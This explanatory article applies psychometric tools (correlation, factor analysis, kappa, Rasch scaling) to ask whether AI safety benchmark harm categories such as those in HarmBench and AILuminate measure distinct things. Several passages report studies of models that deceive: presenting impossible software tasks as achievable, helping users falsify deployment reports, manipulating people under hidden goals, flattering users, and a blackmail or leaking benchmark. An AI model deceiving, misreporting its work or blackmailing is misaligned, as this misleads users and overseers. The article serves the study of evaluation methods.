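# Do AI harm categories measure different things? Psychometric tests of harm taxonomies

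## Harm categories and four meanings of "separate"

AI safety benchmarks are standard sets of prompts or scenarios that researchers use to test how often an AI model behaves in unwanted ways. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In red-team exercises, people or programs attack a model to find failures. In both cases, researchers usually sort the failures into harm categories, such as hate speech, cybercrime, deception or privacy violations, and give a score for each. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, have worked for over a century on how to tell whether two tests with different names measure different things. Researchers have recently begun to ask the same question about harm categories.

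Category scores matter because two models can have the same total score but fail in different categories. For example, the official test for AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories. Imagine two chatbots that each give 240 unsafe responses, or 2%. Chatbot A fails 20 times in every category. Chatbot B fails 5 times in each of eleven categories and 185 times in the twelfth, suicide and self-harm. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) bases grades on the ratio between a system's failure rate and that of a reference system. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts in every category, both chatbots earn "Good" overall, and a school choosing a homework helper by that grade could not tell them apart. Chatbot A also earns "Good" in all twelve categories, while chatbot B earns "Very Good" in eleven and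 "Poor" in suicide and self-harm.

All this assumes that the twelfth score measures something the other scores don't. The 185 failures might reflect a weakness in handling self-harm, or they might come from some unrelated feature of those prompts, in which case a fix aimed at self-harm wouldn't address the cause. Tracing how a category's definition leads to its score shows how this doubt can arise.

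### How a category becomes a number

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, started from company rules. They had GPT-4 condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary, and with that as a guide they wrote harmful behaviours by hand, 510 in all. They sorted these into seven domains: cybercrime and unauthorised intrusion, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. For each behaviour, an attack method produces test prompts, the model responds, and a classifier (a program that assigns labels) marks each response 1 if the model carried out the behaviour and 0 if it did not. The mean of those marks is the attack success rate:

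attack success rate = (number of responses marked 1) ÷ (number of test prompts)

Averaging over behaviours then gives a rate for a domain, or for the whole benchmark.

Each of these steps involves a choice, and the last is easy to overlook. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited the text-only version, which has 100 copyright items and 25 harassment items. A plain average over items therefore gives copyright four times the weight of harassment, though probably nobody decided that copyright matters four times as much.

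HarmBench mostly concerns requests for harmful content. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covers conduct more broadly, with 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction and oversight) and scheming, which includes power-seeking and long-running sabotage. An AI judge scores the tested model's responses from 1 to 5 in each of 904 scenarios. Petrova and Burden put strategic deception under non-manipulation and hiding one's capabilities under honesty. Another team could defend swapping the two, which would change both category scores even if the models behaved the same.

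AILuminate is the nearest thing to an industry standard. Its twelve categories fall into three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
- Contextual hazards, which matter in some applications and not in others: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

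Each category has a written definition of which responses are acceptable. For example, a response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. An ensemble of AI models labels each response as violating or not, and the score is the percentage that violates. MLCommons still uses the twelve categories and publishes a grade for each, along with an overall grade.

The labels apply only to the prompts, though. Ghosh and colleagues told their human annotators to judge whether a response was unacceptable under any category, not which one. If a prompt about defamation gets an answer that helps someone commit fraud, it counts as a defamation failure. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose that later versions identify the hazard in the response itself. A hazard score in AILuminate is therefore the failure rate on prompts written for that hazard, which is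 useful but a little different from the rate at which a model produces that hazard.

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the benchmark, says the developers tried to make the categories mutually exclusive. They could do this before any model had answered a prompt, because they were drafting definitions. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for AI developers, describes all the taxonomies it covers as top-down, meaning that their makers define the categories first and then find or write prompts to match. Categories built this way are defined as distinct from the start, but only models' responses can show whether models treat them as distinct.

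### Constructs, items and factors

In psychometrics, a construct is the attribute that a score is meant to measure, such as a tendency to deceive, which nobody can observe directly. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with a criterion, which people can observe directly. For example, the share of a set of 67 cybercrime prompts that a model refused is a criterion. Inferring the model's willingness to assist cybercriminals, a construct, from that share requires evidence.

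An item is one prompt or scenario together with its scoring rule. A response matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per item. In the invented example below, 1 marks a safe response and 0 an unsafe one.

| | Cybercrime item 1 | Cybercrime item 2 | Hate item 1 | Hate item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Model S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

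Models P and R have the same total, 2 out of 4, but opposite profiles. Any model that passes one cybercrime item passes the other, and the same is true of the two hate items. But a model's cybercrime result doesn't predict its hate result.

Correlation measures this kind of agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the models' scores on one measure rise in a straight line with their scores on the other, 0 means that there is no straight-line relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. In the table, the correlation between the cybercrime and hate scores is 0. Correlation ignores averages, so a difference in difficulty between two categories is not evidence of a second construct. For example, if four models score 60, 70, 80 and 90 on one category and 80, 85, 90 and 95 on another, the correlation is exactly 1 even though the first category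 is harder.

It also depends on which models are in the table. Removing models P and R raises the correlation between cybercrime and hate from 0 to 1, even though the prompts stay the same.

A factor is an unobserved dimension, estimated from the scores, along which models differ. The invented matrix needs two factors, one for each pair of items. With only Q and S left, one factor would be enough. A loading is how strongly an item or category score depends on a factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the general procedure as relating many benchmark scores to a smaller number of constructs. Treating a factor as a construct requires an argument, because a construct is a claim about what produced the pattern in the scores. Kearns finds that in tests of ability, the dominant factor can be little more than a proxy for model size.

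### Four questions

When somebody says that two harm categories are separate, they may mean any of four things.

1. Separate in meaning: people can tell the categories apart, and given the definitions they sort the same prompts into the same boxes.
2. Separate in scores: models' results on the two categories follow different patterns, so that a model's standing on one is a poor guide to its standing on the other.
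3. Separate under intervention: a developer can change one behaviour and leave the other where it was.
4. Separate in use: somebody who sees both scores makes a better decision than somebody who sees one score, or the average.

It is tempting to treat these as four grades of the same evidence. They are different questions, and the answers can come apart.

In an invented example, annotators sort nearly every hate and violent-crime prompt correctly, so the two categories are separate in meaning. Across thirty models the two scores correlate at 0.95, perhaps because every developer trained its models to refuse both, so the categories are barely separate in scores. One developer then trains a model further on hate speech alone. Its hate failures fall by half and its violent-crime failures don't change, so the categories are separate under intervention despite the high correlation. Whether they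 are separate in use depends on the decision being made. A buyer would rank the thirty models much the same way with either score, but the developer needs both scores to decide which training examples to pay for next.

The answers can also fall the other way. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of safety benchmarks, point to earlier work in which prompts under one label, "violent wrongdoing", split into distinct clusters, such as planning an operation and role-playing a story. A reader may be content with the single label. A model may well refuse the plan and write the story. (The clusters alone do not show that any model does this. They group prompts, and only a response matrix can show whether models respond to the groups differently.)

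A model's scores on different measures sometimes diverge sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of eleven language models on robustness, accuracy and toxicity. GPT-4 scored highest on robustness, with 0.91 out of 1, while Llama 2 7B scored highest on avoiding toxic output, with 0.98. Mistral 7B was among the stronger models on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output. The models are now old and the sample is small, but a single ranking would have misdescribed most of them.

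Properties that are easy to define separately can still be hard to change separately. Stanford HAI also describes a study in which researchers tried to improve privacy, fairness, explainability and robustness in image classifiers, one at a time. Adding noise during training to protect individuals' data raised privacy scores on every dataset but lowered accuracy by as much as 33 percentage points in some configurations. No single method improved all four properties. Image classifiers are very different from chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about harm categories such as hate and violent crime.

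### One label for two things, two labels for one

Psychologists call it the jingle fallacy to assume that two things are the same because they share a label, and the jangle fallacy to assume that two things are different because their labels differ.

HarmBench's copyright items are a good candidate for jingle. Mazeika and colleagues score them by checking whether the model reproduced the protected text, so a model can pass either by declining the request or because it never memorised the book. If an analyst pools these items with requests for malware and treats the total as a tendency to refuse, one label covers both a disposition to refuse and whether the model memorised the text, as Stewart and colleagues point out in their audit. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category looks similarly suspect, since it ranges from hacking to arson to labour trafficking.

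AILuminate may also contain a case of jangle. Its definitions of violent crimes, sex-related crimes and nonviolent crimes all use the same wording, under which a response violates the standard if it would enable, encourage or endorse the listed crimes. A single learned habit of declining to help with anything that looks criminal might determine a model's score in all three categories. In that case, a report showing three weak grades would make one problem look like three.

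Jingle may lead a developer to test a fix on half of a category and wrongly assume that it covers the rest. Jangle leads to counting the same evidence several times, or paying three teams to repair one fault. Reading the definitions more closely can raise suspicion of either mistake but cannot confirm it or rule it out, because the question is what drives the models' responses.

### Scores that reflect a cause and scores that add up parts

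Before weak correlations can count against a category, somebody has to say what kind of thing the category is. Psychometrics distinguishes two kinds.

A reflective construct causes its indicators, the observable scores that stand for it. If a model has a general tendency to deceive, that tendency should appear in how it answers an angry customer, a tax inspector and its own developer. In the simplest version, each score has two parts:

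score on item *i* = (loading of item *i*) × (construct) + (noise peculiar to item *i*)

This gives a testable prediction. If the scores and the construct are on a common scale, and the noise in each item is unrelated to the construct and to the noise in other items, then the correlation between two items must equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56. If the observed correlation across a large and varied set of models is 0.05, then either at least one of the items depends on the construct far less than assumed, or the construct does not exist.

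A formative composite is instead built by adding up its parts. The standard example is the Apgar score, for which doctors and midwives rate a newborn from 0 to 2 on each of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The sum, from 0 to 10, indicates how urgently the baby needs help. Nobody supposes that an underlying quantity called "Apgar" causes both the pulse and the skin colour. If the two correlated weakly across babies, that would be a reason to keep both, since each would carry information that the other lacked.

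So weak correlations count against a reflective reading but not against a formative one. A formative composite can still fail if it omits a part that matters, gives the parts weights that nobody can defend, or doesn't help with the decision people use it for.

AILuminate's overall score is most naturally read as a formative composite. It adds up violations across twelve hazards, and it would remain a reasonable summary of a product's record even if the twelve were unrelated. The scores for single categories are harder to classify. A newspaper reader who sees a poor grade for deception will take it to mean that the model is deceptive, which is a reflective reading. A benchmark's makers can always legitimately say that the category is only a tally of certain failures, but a tally gives no reason to expect the same failures on different prompts or to expect that one fix will correct them all.

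*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 61.2% of the benchmarks it examined defined their target as a composite of several abilities and 36.5% as a single whole. This split does not quite match the distinction between formative and reflective measurement, because several sub-abilities can share a single cause. But it suggests that many benchmark makers already think of their targets as combinations of abilities. Bean and colleagues advise them to measure each component separately.

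### What makes a score valid

In psychometrics, validity means whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it, and researchers have long disagreed about what it is a property of.

*The Concept of Validity*, a 2004 article by Denny Borsboom and two colleagues, defines validity strictly. As Stewart and colleagues summarise it, validity requires that the construct be real and that differences in it cause the differences in test results. On this view, a deception score is invalid if there is no such thing as a model's tendency to deceive, even if the score has good correlations and sensible uses. The definition also excludes formative composites as measurements, since a sum does not cause its own parts.

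Michael Kane argues, most famously in a 2013 article, that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the score itself. A conclusion drawn from a score is valid if the evidence supports it. Salaudeen and colleagues take a similar view and note that professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse it, while Borsboom dissents. In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is fair evidence that the system can solve textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because that is a much broader claim.

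Suppose a model refuses 95% of AILuminate's privacy prompts. On Kane's view, one can defend the claim that it will refuse most new prompts of the same sort without deciding whether a "privacy disposition" exists. For Borsboom, the whole question is whether that disposition exists, and experiments that change behaviour test this more directly than correlations do. Kane's approach seems better for a buyer, who mostly needs a prediction. A developer who wants to fix the cause of a failure has to ask whether that cause exists, which is close to Borsboom's question.

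On either view, two kinds of evidence are important. Convergent validity is the degree to which tests of the same construct agree, so two deception benchmarks that rank models in unrelated ways lack it. Discriminant validity is the degree to which tests of different constructs can be told apart by their results. A deception benchmark and a toxicity benchmark lack it if their results are interchangeable.

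### How rarely anyone checks

Bean and colleagues selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark from 46,114 papers at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, and divided the 445 among 29 expert reviewers. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested or unclear. Such definitions were common in benchmarks of alignment (how well a model's behaviour accords with what people intend), which had targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

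The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also less precise than their decimals imply. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even with a wide margin for error, roughly half of the papers presented a test without arguing that it tested the right thing.

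Most of those benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or writing code. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, and the results are no better. In 79%, the main or only measure was the pass or fail rate, which counts a rude remark and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each. Only 36 distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Yu and colleagues single out HarmBench for reporting one attack success rate across very different kinds of harm.

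Neither set of figures is a count of benchmarks whose makers checked that their categories were distinct. Bean and colleagues come closest, reporting that 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others aimed at similar targets. Such a comparison can show that two tests of deception agree. Finding out whether a deception score differs from a toxicity score requires running both tests on the same models.

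## Checking whether definitions and labels overlap

The easiest test of a taxonomy needs no model scores. A researcher reads the definitions to see whether one response could belong in two categories, then checks whether people who apply the labels can tell them apart. If annotators use "deception" and "manipulation" interchangeably, that explains a high correlation between the two scores, and researchers don't need a factor analysis to discover it.

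### Five names and what they cover

Lists of unwanted model behaviour often include deception, manipulation, sycophancy, hallucination and toxicity, but researchers disagree about what each term covers. For deception, they mainly disagree about whether it requires intent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts any output that systematically causes or sustains false beliefs in people, whatever process produced it. This definition avoids the question of whether models have intentions, but it makes an invented citation deceptive even if the model was only completing a familiar pattern. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to deliberate attempts to make someone believe what the model itself takes to be false.

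Hallucination usually means a confident false statement. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines it more generally as inaccurate world modelling that a user can see in the output. The "world" may be a document. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no address. This is a hallucination only if the answer was supposed to match the passage rather than reality.

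*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic if the user reveals a belief, preference or self-image, the response shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or independence. A response can meet this definition without saying anything false, for example by praising a business plan and leaving out its obvious flaw. Warmth alone is not enough. Existing benchmarks test a mixture of behaviors. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes one that varies the timing and strength of a user's objections, one that tests whether a model protects the user's self-image, and one that checks whether it accepts a false premise in a mathematical proof.

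Manipulation has the least settled definition. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define it as influence that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) emphasizes covertness, meaning how unaware a person is of the way a system is trying to change them. An open appeal to guilt is on DeepMind's list of manipulative cues but isn't very covert. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds incentives, intent and harm as possible elements of the definition, and finds no consensus.

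The definition of toxicity overlaps least with those of the other categories. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) explains that Perspective, a widely used scoring tool, treats a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, so whether the comment is true doesn't affect its label.

These definitions do not fit into a single hierarchy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) classifies sycophancy as a type of hallucination, Shi and colleagues classify it as a type of deception, and DarkBench, a benchmark that Akbulut and colleagues review, treats it as one of several manipulative design patterns. Akbulut and colleagues also place deception inside manipulation. Combining their scheme with that of Shi and colleagues would make every hallucinated citation an act of manipulation, which presumably neither team intends.

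Shi and colleagues give an example that shows the difficulty, in which a model falsely says that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement for treating anxiety. Suppose the user had already mentioned believing in the supplement. The table applies the definitions above to three reasons the model might make the claim.

| Why the model makes the claim | Deception, by effect | Deception, by intent | Manipulation | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
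|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the evidence and would tell anybody the same | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| It has the evidence, but training rewarded agreement | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | No |
| It has the evidence, and a false belief will keep the user chatting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row, a single false sentence counts as deception, manipulation and sycophancy. The "probably" in the middle row is based on an example from Wu and colleagues, in which a chatbot correctly names Intel as the developer of the first commercial microprocessor, then switches to AMD when the user says they are loyal to AMD. Wu and colleagues call this deception, but it is also a clear case of sycophancy.

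Categories can overlap in one direction only, since manipulation can occur without deception even if deception always counts as manipulation. In DeepMind's experiments, one version of the model had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues still found manipulative cues in 8.8% of its responses on public policy, compared with 30.3% when they told the model to use such cues. Appeals to fear were among the most common cues, and a model can frighten someone using only true statements.

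Benchmarks have mostly tested the part of deception that most resembles hallucination. Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks by how goal-directed the behaviour was and by what the model misrepresented and how. All 50 tested fabrication, but only 18% tested the omission of relevant facts, and three touched on statements that are true but misleading. A poor score for "deception" may therefore mostly reflect poor factual accuracy.

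### Telling a lie from a mistake

The sentence about the supplement is identical in all three rows, so nobody can choose the right label from it alone. Shi and colleagues similarly argue that whether deception is strategic depends on the best explanation of the output.

In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a model's reasoning to distinguish deception from hallucination or capability failure in software engineering. In half of their scenarios, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. The model writes its reasoning in one field and its answer in another. If the reasoning shows that the model noticed the problem, but the answer still presents the goal as achievable, the response counts as deceptive. If the model never noticed the problem, the response counts as hallucination or capability failure. If the model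 points out the problem and declines or suggests a realistic alternative, the response counts as honest. Across seven models under neutral conditions, an AI judge labelled 49.88% of responses deceptive and only 2.02% as hallucination or capability failure.

The rule is clear and draws the distinction that a developer needs, but it depends on models' written reasoning to show what they detect. If a model detected the contradiction but left it out of its reasoning, the rule would misclassify the failure as a lack of capability. The distinction was also barely tested, since the judge never used the capability label in five of the benchmark's six software development stages.

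The same benchmark uses "deception" for helping a user mislead other people, for example by writing a false report of a successful deployment. GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the impossible tasks but helped in 44.17% of the tasks where a user wanted to mislead others. A single deception rate would hide that difference.

Wu and colleagues test for deception by looking for inconsistent answers instead of reading the model's reasoning. They give a model facts about which invented people can contact each other, and ask whether a message could get from one person to another. Their behaviour score is the probability that the model gets a long puzzle wrong but a shorter, related one right in the same conversation. Their intention score measures whether the model leans toward one kind of answer on equally hard puzzles. They treat high values on both as evidence of deception, because a model that hallucinates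 is consistently wrong and so has a low behaviour score, while a model that guesses has no lean and so has a low intention score.

Both scores rose with task difficulty in most of the 16 models tested. This could be because models deceive more on hard tasks, or because they lose track of long puzzles and default to an answer they tend to give, so the two scores together don't fully separate lying from inability.

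### Measuring overlap between labels

Once annotators have applied two labels to the same responses, simple statistics can show how much the labels overlap. In this invented example, annotator A reads 1,000 responses and may give each one both labels, one or neither.

| | Manipulation | No manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No deception | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

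Co-occurrence is the share of responses with one label that also have the other. It depends on where one starts: 80% of the deceptive responses are manipulative, but only 40% of the manipulative ones are deceptive. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes/no labels, gives a single figure. Call the four inner cells *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading from left to right and top to bottom:

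phi = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)) = 60,000 ÷ 120,000 = 0.50

Phi can be moderate even when one category lies entirely inside another. If all 100 deceptive responses were also manipulative, phi would reach only 0.67, because manipulation is twice as common as deception. Both co-occurrence percentages are therefore worth reporting alongside phi.

None of these figures shows whether people can tell the labels apart. For that, annotator B has to label the same responses. A confusion matrix sets one annotator's choices against the other's:

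| Annotator A ↓ / Annotator B → | Both labels | Deception only | Manipulation only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels | 72 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Deception only | 1 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Manipulation only | 6 | 0 | 100 | 14 |
| Neither | 1 | 2 | 14 | 763 |

The annotators agree about deception on 982 of the 1,000 responses, but raw agreement flatters them. Each uses the label 10% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of responses by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

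kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.982 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.90

Kappa for manipulation is also 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. Annotators also label 80% of deceptive responses manipulative, but one annotator never chooses "deception only" where another chooses "manipulation only". Most of their disagreements are about whether a response is manipulative at all. Frequent co-occurrence therefore doesn't prove that two categories are the same.

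Rare co-occurrence doesn't prove that two categories differ. If the guidelines allow only one label per response, the two labels never co-occur, even if annotators choose between them at random.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to several annotators. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can be calculated when some ratings are missing, and on ordered scales it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

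These corrections matter for the boundary between lies and mistakes. Liu and colleagues had two researchers label 50 responses to the impossible tasks, and the two agreed on 92%. If they used the three labels at the judge's overall rates, chance agreement would be about 48% and kappa about 0.85, which is good. But at those rates only about one of the 50 responses would be a capability failure, so the agreement figure mostly reflects how well people distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. It provides very little evidence about how well they distinguish deception from incapacity.

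Scoring instructions can also create overlap. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had an AI judge rate 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy and truthfulness, and found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. Keough interprets this to mean that pleasing users makes responses less accurate. But the rubric gives its worst truthfulness score to responses that invent facts or agree with the user's errors, so agreeing with an error can worsen both scores. Some of the correlation therefore comes from the rubric itself, and the published figure isn't enough to determine how much.

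### Harm labels in practice

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset from Peking University, gives the fullest published example of label overlap. People and AI models together labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with 19 harm categories. The highest reported correlation was 0.55, between economic crime and white-collar crime. This is unsurprising because embezzlement fits both definitions, as an illegal act for economic benefit and an abuse of professional power for personal gain. Insults also overlapped with discrimination, and privacy violations with cybercrime. Most other pairs had low or negative correlations, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the categories work.

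That conclusion is a little generous, because language models wrote most of the prompts for one category at a time, which keeps correlations low. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators labelled inconsistently and that finer categories were harder to keep separate. Anyone who designs a taxonomy faces this trade-off between detail and overlap. Merging the two crime categories would remove their overlap, but a bank might want to know whether a chatbot helps customers launder money or employees take bribes.

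In earlier work at Anthropic, reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack on a language model had succeeded. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* and had three reviewers reread 1,000 of them. On a five-point scale of attack success, Fleiss's kappa between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. These figures only measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded, but a failure rate for a harm category also requires judging what kind of harm the attack involved. The reviewers could also give each attack up to two of 20 topic tags, and they often chose "Other", so the list had missed some of what attackers tried.

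Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, examined three popular datasets and found substantial inconsistency in the annotations, particularly between labels with similar meanings, such as "abusive" and "hate".

### What clusters of prompts can show

Another approach sorts the prompts with an algorithm instead of annotators. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) pooled prompts from five safety datasets, including AILuminate. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lay close together. The researchers then compressed these lists into a two-dimensional map and divided it into six clusters, including hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

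Their measure of separation is the silhouette score. For each prompt, *a* is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, and *b* the average distance to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ (the larger of *a* and *b*)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and 0 means a prompt lies on the border between two clusters. Bennion and colleagues report an average of 0.470, which corresponds to a prompt about half as far from its own cluster as from the nearest other cluster.

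This separation is moderate, and the method made it easier to find because Bennion and colleagues tried several combinations of embedding model, compression method and distance measure, then kept one of those with the highest silhouette scores. GPT-4 then named the clusters from a handful of prompts in each. Two of the datasets had median prompt lengths above 700 characters, while the other three had medians between 55 and 136. One of the datasets with longer prompts concentrates on privacy and the other on self-harm, so some clusters may partly reflect a dataset's style.

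As with the "violent wrongdoing" prompts, even perfect clusters would show nothing about how models behave, because no model answered the prompts. For example, a model might refuse every direct request but comply whenever the request is written as a film script. It would fail on scripts in all six clusters, and its score on each cluster would depend mostly on how many scripts that cluster contained. Clustering is still useful for finding gaps and duplicates in a set of prompts.

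### Ten labels on one scale

Hate speech researchers have worked on overlapping labels for longer than chatbot researchers have. The 2021 review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* treats hate speech as a subset of both offensive and abusive language. Some datasets let annotators mark a toxic comment as an insult, a threat and an identity attack at once. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) also counts identity attacks as hate speech. Because these categories overlap by definition or can apply to the same comment, their labels can't be expected to be independent.

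*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes use of the overlap. Annotators answer ten questions about each comment, on matters ranging from disrespect and insult to dehumanisation, violence and genocide. A Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, places comments, questions and annotators on one scale. It predicts the odds that an annotator picks an answer over the next milder one:

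log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − threshold for that answer

An annotator's "severity" is how high their bar for hatefulness is. Suppose a comment has hatefulness 2, and the annotator's severity and the threshold are both 0. If the insult question has difficulty −1, the log odds are 3, or about 20 to 1 in favour of the more hateful answer. If the genocide question has difficulty 3, the log odds are −1, or nearly 3 to 1 against. Nearly all comments that call for genocide will therefore also count as insulting, but few insulting comments will call for genocide. Besides being the same or unrelated, two labels can mark different degrees of one trait, as these two do in this model.

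The model assumes a single dimension, and researchers then check how well the ratings fit that assumption. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) instead expected more than one dimension and used factor analysis to build a scale with several, drawing on the content of the speech, its target and its impact.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the Rasch approach to nine language models, using a corpus of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people had annotated. A scale built from the models' ratings ordered comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree", and often it didn't. The models still agreed well with one another on violence, with an alpha of 0.758. Raters can agree closely while all misusing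 the scale in the same way, so a high kappa or alpha is necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy label.

### The Social Sycophancy Scale

The review *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that none of the metrics it covered measured whether people perceive a model as sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. Participants each read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot on a list of statements. The researchers began with 30 statements and 291 people, cut the list to 16 and then 8 with another 291, and tested the final list on a further 295.

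Factor analysis of the ratings gave three factors: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without questioning it), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The excitement factor is based on only two statements. In the last sample, correlations between the factors ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and a single-factor model fitted significantly worse than the three-factor model. The three-factor model's RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.11, just over the usual limit of 0.10, apparently because two of the statements were so similar in meaning.

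The best evidence for keeping the factors separate is that they correlate with trust in opposite directions. In the last sample, people trusted obsequious chatbots less (a correlation of −0.34) and excited ones more (0.25). The total score correlated with trust at only −0.11, so a developer who looked at the total alone would miss both correlations.

Rehani and colleagues also had GPT-4, Gemini and Claude models apply the scale to 838 conversations. Half of the chatbots had instructions to agree and flatter, and the rest to challenge the user. Human readers rated the flattering chatbots about 0.4 points higher on excitement, on a five-point scale. The AI raters rated them 1.85 to 2.21 points higher, close to the gaps they found for agreement and flattery. The AI raters appear to have formed one overall impression and applied it to all three factors, which casts doubt on the paper's conclusion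 that automated raters can do the work of human ones.

The same design makes it harder to interpret the general factor, a single factor on which all eight statements load. It accounted for about 61% of the variance in total scores in the last sample, which Rehani and colleagues take as evidence of one underlying construct. But the researchers had switched agreement and flattery on or off at the same time, so the two would rise and fall together across these conversations even if they were unrelated in ordinary models. To find out whether they go together in models that nobody has instructed to flatter, researchers would need scores from many such models.

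## Collecting scores that can reveal a difference

Researchers need a response matrix, which records each model's result on each item, to test whether two harm categories are separate in scores. Noise in the matrix makes one construct look like two. Testing models that range from very weak to very strong can hide the difference between two constructs. Saturation, where nearly every model passes nearly every item, can hide both a difference and a connection between the categories.

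### Noise and reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between models and not from chance. To estimate it, researchers often split a category's items into halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than the whole, so they then adjust the result with the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of whole test = 2 × (correlation between halves) ÷ (1 + correlation between halves)

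*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, examined a test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. It split the test into a blackmail half and a leaking half. The two halves correlated at 0.54, which gives a reliability of 0.70. Because the halves differ in content, that modest figure could reflect noise or a real difference between the two behaviours. Splitting the test at random avoids this ambiguity.

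Unreliable scores pull correlations toward zero, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in the two scores are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score A × reliability of score B)

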